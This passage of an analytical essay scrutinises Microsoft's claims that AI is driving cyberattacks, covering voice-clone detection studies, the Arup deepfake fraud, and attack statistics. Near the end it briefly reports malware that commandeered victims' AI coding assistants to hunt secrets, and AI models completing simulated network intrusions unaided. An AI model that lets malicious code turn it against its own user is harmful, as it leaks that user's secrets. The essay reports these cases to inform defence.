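"Sound like anyone" is the weaker part of the claim. Wang and colleagues had listeners rate VALL-E's speech on two standard collections of English recordings. It beat the best earlier system on both naturalness and similarity to the speaker, and on one collection it scored 0.04 points higher for naturalness than the real recordings, which is effectively a tie. But the tests covered only English, and a high similarity rating doesn't show that the speech would deceive someone who knows the speaker. The month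 after Jakkal's keynote, Microsoft researchers described a successor in *VALL-E 2* (2024) as the first system of its kind to reach "human parity".

### Whether listeners can tell

Newer experiments have used commercial tools. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with an ElevenLabs service that costs as little as $5 a month. A magician earned $150 for using ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden in calls that told voters to stay away from the January 2024 New Hampshire primary.

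The researchers played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. By comparison, they typically said yes to only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They recognised 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and wrongly called about a third of the real voices AI.

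Real victims could do better or worse than this. The listeners had never met the speakers, and an employee who talks to a manager every day might notice a phrase the manager wouldn't use. The clips also averaged only about five seconds, and longer ones were easier to judge. But the people judging whether a voice was real knew that some were fake, while someone who answers the phone at work usually isn't considering that possibility.

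Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones could sound as real as human recordings. They gave the cloning tool about four minutes of speech per person and cleaned up both the real and the cloned clips. Their result shows how good clones can be under favourable conditions, but it doesn't test the three-second claim.

Training people to listen more carefully has not helped much so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brain activity began to differ between real and AI voices after brief training with both, but they got no better at telling them apart. Longer training might work, though it would have to keep up with improving clones. Detection software mostly works on recordings after the event, as Barrington and colleagues point out, so it is little help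 during a call.

### The fraud against Arup

The best-known deepfake fraud happened a few months before Jakkal's keynote. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for secret transactions. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

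The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the video call removed those doubts. Until recently, seeing several familiar faces was a sensible way to confirm an odd request. Senior people at large companies often have hours of speech and video online, so the attackers didn't need to be able to clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

The call to head office would have stopped the fraud if the employee had made it before the first transfer, using a number from the company directory rather than one from the message. A rule that a second person must independently confirm large payments to new accounts would probably have worked too. Both are old checks that don't depend on whether the deception involves AI. Trying to spot the fakes would have been a poor defence, since listeners do badly at this in experiments.

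### What fraud statistics can show

One case cannot show how common such frauds are, and official figures from that period don't help much. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024 came to $16.6 billion. About $2.8 billion of that came from business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a business account to obtain payments. The FBI sorted the losses by type of crime, not by the tools used, so the totals do not show how much of the money criminals stole with the help of AI.

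The number of complaints is no better as a guide. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. LLMs cannot explain most of that rise, because the yearly number had already passed 300,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

The ninth issue of *Cyber Signals*, published by Microsoft in April 2025, was about AI-assisted fraud, including fake online shops and fake job interviews. In it, Microsoft said it had thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts over the previous year. That total includes attempts that didn't use AI. It also counts money that criminals failed to get, so it can't be compared with the losses the FBI reports.

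The 2025 *Digital Defense Report* refers readers to that issue in a passage on forged identity documents, where Microsoft claims that the use of AI-generated IDs grew by 195% worldwide. The figure comes from a TechRadar article, not Microsoft's own data. The passage gives no starting number, so it is unclear how many forgeries the increase represents.

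## What Microsoft's attack counts show about AI

Like the fraud totals, the attack counts that Jakkal cited don't show which tools the attackers used. In the article for Microsoft Canada, Jakkal wrote that attacks had risen from 579 a second in 2021 to 7,000 a second in 2024, and that the number of threat actors Microsoft tracked had grown from 300 to more than 1,500 in a year. Jakkal also wrote that a breach came an average of 72 minutes after someone clicked a malicious link. In the 2024 RSA keynote, according to ITPro, Jakkal said that identity attacks, which target people's accounts, had increased tenfold in a year. Jakkal also cited a count of more than 30 billion phishing emails in 2024, which comes from the March 2025 announcement of AI agents.

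### Password attacks

The figures 579 and 7,000 both count password attacks, although Jakkal's article introduces them as cyberattacks in general. The lower figure appeared in a 2021 Microsoft post, in which Jakkal put the yearly total at 18 billion, and the higher one is from the 2024 *Digital Defense Report*. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate* explains that the data came from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, and that Microsoft had blocked these attacks. For the years between, Jakkal gave one figure in a VentureBeat interview, and Microsoft published others.

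| Period | Password attacks per second | Approximate number per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 579 | 50 million |
| A year later, from Jakkal's interview | 921 | 80 million |
| 2022 | 1,287 | 111 million |
| 2023 | 4,000 | 346 million |
| 2024 | 7,000 | 605 million |

The rate more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. It rose most steeply the year after, but attackers could have caused that rise without AI. They have long used simple programs to try leaked or common passwords on huge numbers of accounts, and they can multiply the attempts by running more of these programs. An LLM might help with the guesses, as Jakkal suggested in the keynote, but an attacker with better guesses needs fewer attempts.

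The size of the rise also depends on the starting figure. Security Affairs reported another Microsoft count for 2021, of 25.6 billion blocked attempts to guess passwords, or about 810 a second. Starting from that figure, the rate had risen about ninefold by 2024 instead of twelvefold.

Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024) says the company's customers faced more than 600 million attacks a day, "ranging from ransomware to phishing to identity attacks". This number, the best known from the 2024 report, is probably the count of password attacks in another form. At 7,000 a second, password attacks alone come to 605 million a day, which would account for nearly all of the total. Most of the 600 million were therefore failed logins, which is much less alarming than the list suggests.

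### The tenfold increase

Jakkal's tenfold figure comes from the 2023 *Digital Defense Report*, in which Microsoft said that attempted password attacks on cloud accounts had risen more than tenfold, to an average of 4,000 a second. Microsoft's white paper *Secure Identities* gives the monthly counts behind that increase, about 3 billion in 2022 and over 30 billion in the same period of 2023.

Thirty billion attacks a month is about 11,500 a second, nearly three times the stated average of 4,000 a second. The most likely explanation is that the 30 billion describes a few very busy months and the 4,000 a longer period. By the yearly averages in the table, password attacks roughly tripled from 2022 to 2023. That is still a large increase, but in May 2024 Jakkal presented the more dramatic comparison as if it were current.

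The white paper also contains a more obvious error. It gives the rate at which Microsoft processed security signals as over 750 billion a second, about a thousand times the rate of 65 trillion a day that the company reported for 2023. "Billion" is presumably a typo for "million".

### Phishing emails, threat actors and the 72 minutes

Thirty billion phishing emails a year is about 82 million a day, or roughly one in 60 of the emails that Microsoft screens. Microsoft detected more in 2021, 35.7 billion, according to Security Affairs. The two counts may not cover exactly the same products, so it isn't certain that phishing declined, but they give no sign that LLMs caused a surge in it.

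Counting emails is a poor way to detect AI's effect. In the phishing experiments, AI helped attackers mainly by tailoring emails cheaply. If a criminal replaced a million identical emails with 100,000 tailored ones that fooled more people, Microsoft's count would fall even though the danger had grown.

The rise in tracked threat actors is even weaker evidence about AI. The February 2024 count included 160 state-linked groups. By October, when the 2024 report came out, Microsoft was tracking more than 1,500 groups, including over 600 linked to states, 300 cybercrime groups and 200 running influence operations, which try to sway opinion and may not involve hacking. Governments are unlikely to have set up more than 400 new hacking groups in eight months. Microsoft more likely found groups that already existed, split some into smaller ones or widened its definition. The number of active groups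 may have grown too, but we can't tell by how much from these counts.

Jakkal's article gives no source for the 72 minutes and no earlier figure to compare it with, so it doesn't show that attackers are getting faster. It also doesn't define a breach. Reading one person's email takes much less work than gaining control of a company's network.

### Attempts, successes and signals

More attempted attacks can lead to more break-ins, but not if Microsoft blocks the additional attempts. The 2024 report gives an example involving ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft said encounters linked to ransomware had risen to 2.75 times their earlier level, while the number of attacks that got as far as encrypting files had fallen sharply. Someone who saw only the first number would conclude the problem was getting much worse.

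These counts also can't separate attacks that use AI from those that don't. The record of a failed login includes the account, the time and the address it came from, but not whether a person, an ordinary program or an LLM chose the password. Emails and malware sometimes contain stylistic clues, but those are unreliable.

In its March 2025 announcement, Microsoft used a still looser measure, saying that it was processing 84 trillion signals a day, "revealing the exponential growth in cyberattacks". A signal is a piece of security data from a device, account or online service, and many signals come from people's ordinary work. The daily total rose from over 100 trillion in the 2025 *Microsoft Digital Defense Report* to over 165 trillion in the 2026 report. Over the same period, the number of new malware files that Microsoft blocked each day rose only from 4.5 million to 4.7 million, and its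 daily detections of risky account activity fell from 38 million to 31 million. The growth in signals mostly shows that Microsoft is collecting more data.

### Would cybercrime be the third-largest economy?

In the same 2024 keynote, Jakkal said that cybercrime would have the world's third-largest GDP if it were a country. This comparison comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a US research firm. According to ThePrint, the firm predicted that cybercrime would cause $6 trillion of damage in 2021, which it ranked behind only the economies of the United States and China. It expected the cost to grow by 15% a year and reach $10.5 trillion in 2025.

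Cybersecurity Ventures (2025) still used $10.5 trillion as its figure for 2025. Six trillion dollars growing at 15% a year for four years comes to the same amount, so the figure looks like the old forecast carried forward, not a new measurement. The firm's forecast for 2031 is about $12.2 trillion, which implies growth of only 2.5% a year. At the old rate, it would have been $24 trillion. Whatever the reason for the lower rate, the firm's estimates are not evidence that AI is accelerating cybercrime.

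The comparison with countries is also wrong in principle. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, while the damage from cybercrime is what victims lose. Suppose a gang shuts down a factory, costs it $10 million in lost business and collects a $500,000 ransom. The damage is more than $10 million, but the gang has taken in only $500,000 and produced nothing. If the factory then pays a firm to repair its systems, that work counts towards the GDP of the country where it happens.

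Estimates of what criminals take are much lower. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from UNICRI, the United Nations institute that studies crime, cites research by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance suggesting that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. That figure leaves out many costs, such as the factory's lost business. Even so, for the total to reach $10.5 trillion, all other harm from cybercrime would have to be more than 20 times the scam losses. The losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024 were lower still, at $16.6 billion.

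### What the 2024 and 2025 reports say about AI

Each *Digital Defense Report* covers the 12 months to the end of June. When Microsoft presented the 2024 edition, it first discussed the role of cyberattacks in conflicts between countries, then said criminal gangs were "also fueling the escalation" by sharing tools with state-linked groups. Its first explanation for the rise in attacks was therefore not AI. Microsoft's best-documented cases of attackers using AI that year were still those of the five groups in its research with OpenAI.

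AI is much more prominent in the 2025 report. In the introduction, Microsoft executives Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy wrote that attackers were using AI to deceive people on a larger scale, look for software flaws, spread through networks and avoid security controls. They added that autonomous malware and AI agents could now change tactics during an attack. But in the chapter on threats, Microsoft wrote that "the daily threats organizations face largely remain the same", meaning opportunistic attacks on known weaknesses. Its investigators found that 28% of breaches began with phishing or other deception, 18% with unpatched web systems and 12% with exposed remote-access services. Money was the main theme of Microsoft's launch post, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Only 4% of attacks with a known motive were purely for espionage.

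The 2025 report includes one direct count of AI use. Zhou's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China* (2025) reports that Microsoft identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from state adversaries in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in July 2023. This count is better evidence about AI than counts of failed logins, but it mostly covers influence campaigns rather than break-ins, and it compares single months. Some of the increase may also come from Microsoft getting better at recognising such content.

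### Testing the earlier claims against the 2026 report

Microsoft published the 2026 report on 1 October, after Jakkal had left, so it can be used to check Jakkal's earlier claims. Its strongest evidence is about speed. According to Microsoft's *CISO Cheat Sheet* (2026), a summary for security managers, the median time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack on it had fallen below 24 hours. Researchers and companies were also finding flaws faster than organisations could fix them. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 40,000 newly published flaws in the first half of the year. AI helped to find some of these, but defenders also use AI to find flaws, so this is not a count of attacks either.

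The report also shows that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier (Markovic, 2026, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*). Attacks on flaws in internet-facing software rose from 15% to 24%. Both increases would be expected if AI were making phishing more convincing and flaws easier to exploit.

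But the 7% is hard to reconcile with the 28% in the 2025 report. The older figure included other kinds of deception, such as the ClickFix trick, which may explain most of the gap. The 2026 report shows phishing more than tripling, even though its headline figure is slightly lower than the 2025 report's. These figures are shares of the cases Microsoft investigated, so they can also change because different customers asked for help.

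The individual cases are more informative than the counts. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity looked for AI coding assistants on infected computers and used them to search for passwords and other secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. This use of victims' own AI tools supports Jakkal's later warnings about protecting agents. Other attackers made browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and collected users' conversations, which can contain code and login details. These extensions were installed nearly 900,000 times.

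Microsoft also traces how much of an attack AI can run by itself. In 2025 the leading example was the spying campaign Anthropic reported. By mid-2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, independently found that GPT-5.5 could finish a simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft's imitation network had no defenders, so its test doesn't show whether the models can get past a competent security team.

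The first documented case of an automated ransomware extortion attack, which the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, came in early July 2026, four months before the fully automated attack that Google reported. Microsoft saw intrusions that shared elements with JADEPUFFER, in which the attackers got in through exposed services running software with known flaws.

Even so, Microsoft wrote that the volume of attacks run by AI remained low and that people still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions. Its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, concluded that AI reduces the effort needed for existing kinds of attack but does not create new ones. This fits Jakkal's view that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but gives much less support to Jakkal's 2025 suggestion to TechRadar that AI was increasing the number of attacks.

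### How other evidence compares

Researchers outside Microsoft mostly reached similar conclusions in 2026. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on research showing that attackers had used AI to find flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Studies released around the Black Hat security conference in August found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods (*Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*, THE Journal, 2026). The security company Sophos was more sceptical, concluding in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that AI had not brought a "sea change for practical defense". Both findings can be true, because faster attacks can call for the same precautions while leaving defenders less time to take them.

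CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Microsoft described attacks run by AI as rare. The two statements can both be true, because an attack might count as "linked" to AI if a criminal used a chatbot to polish one email. The 84% figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "linked", but it doesn't mean that AI carried out 84% of ransomware attacks.

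A study of breaches, like the one in which Verizon found little sign of AI in 2023, covers successful attacks in detail but misses failed attempts and breaches that victims never noticed or reported. Microsoft's counts are stronger on breadth, because the company sees billions of users and millions of organisations and records failed attacks as well as successful ones. An odd login at one small business may be recognisable as part of a campaign when Microsoft sees the same thing at a thousand others.

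That breadth makes the counts useful for tracking which methods attackers try and whom they target, despite Microsoft's interest in selling protection. Microsoft could make them much more useful by publishing how many accounts attackers take over for every million it protects. If that rate rose while customers' defences stayed the same, it would be evidence that attackers were getting better, though researchers would still have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI.
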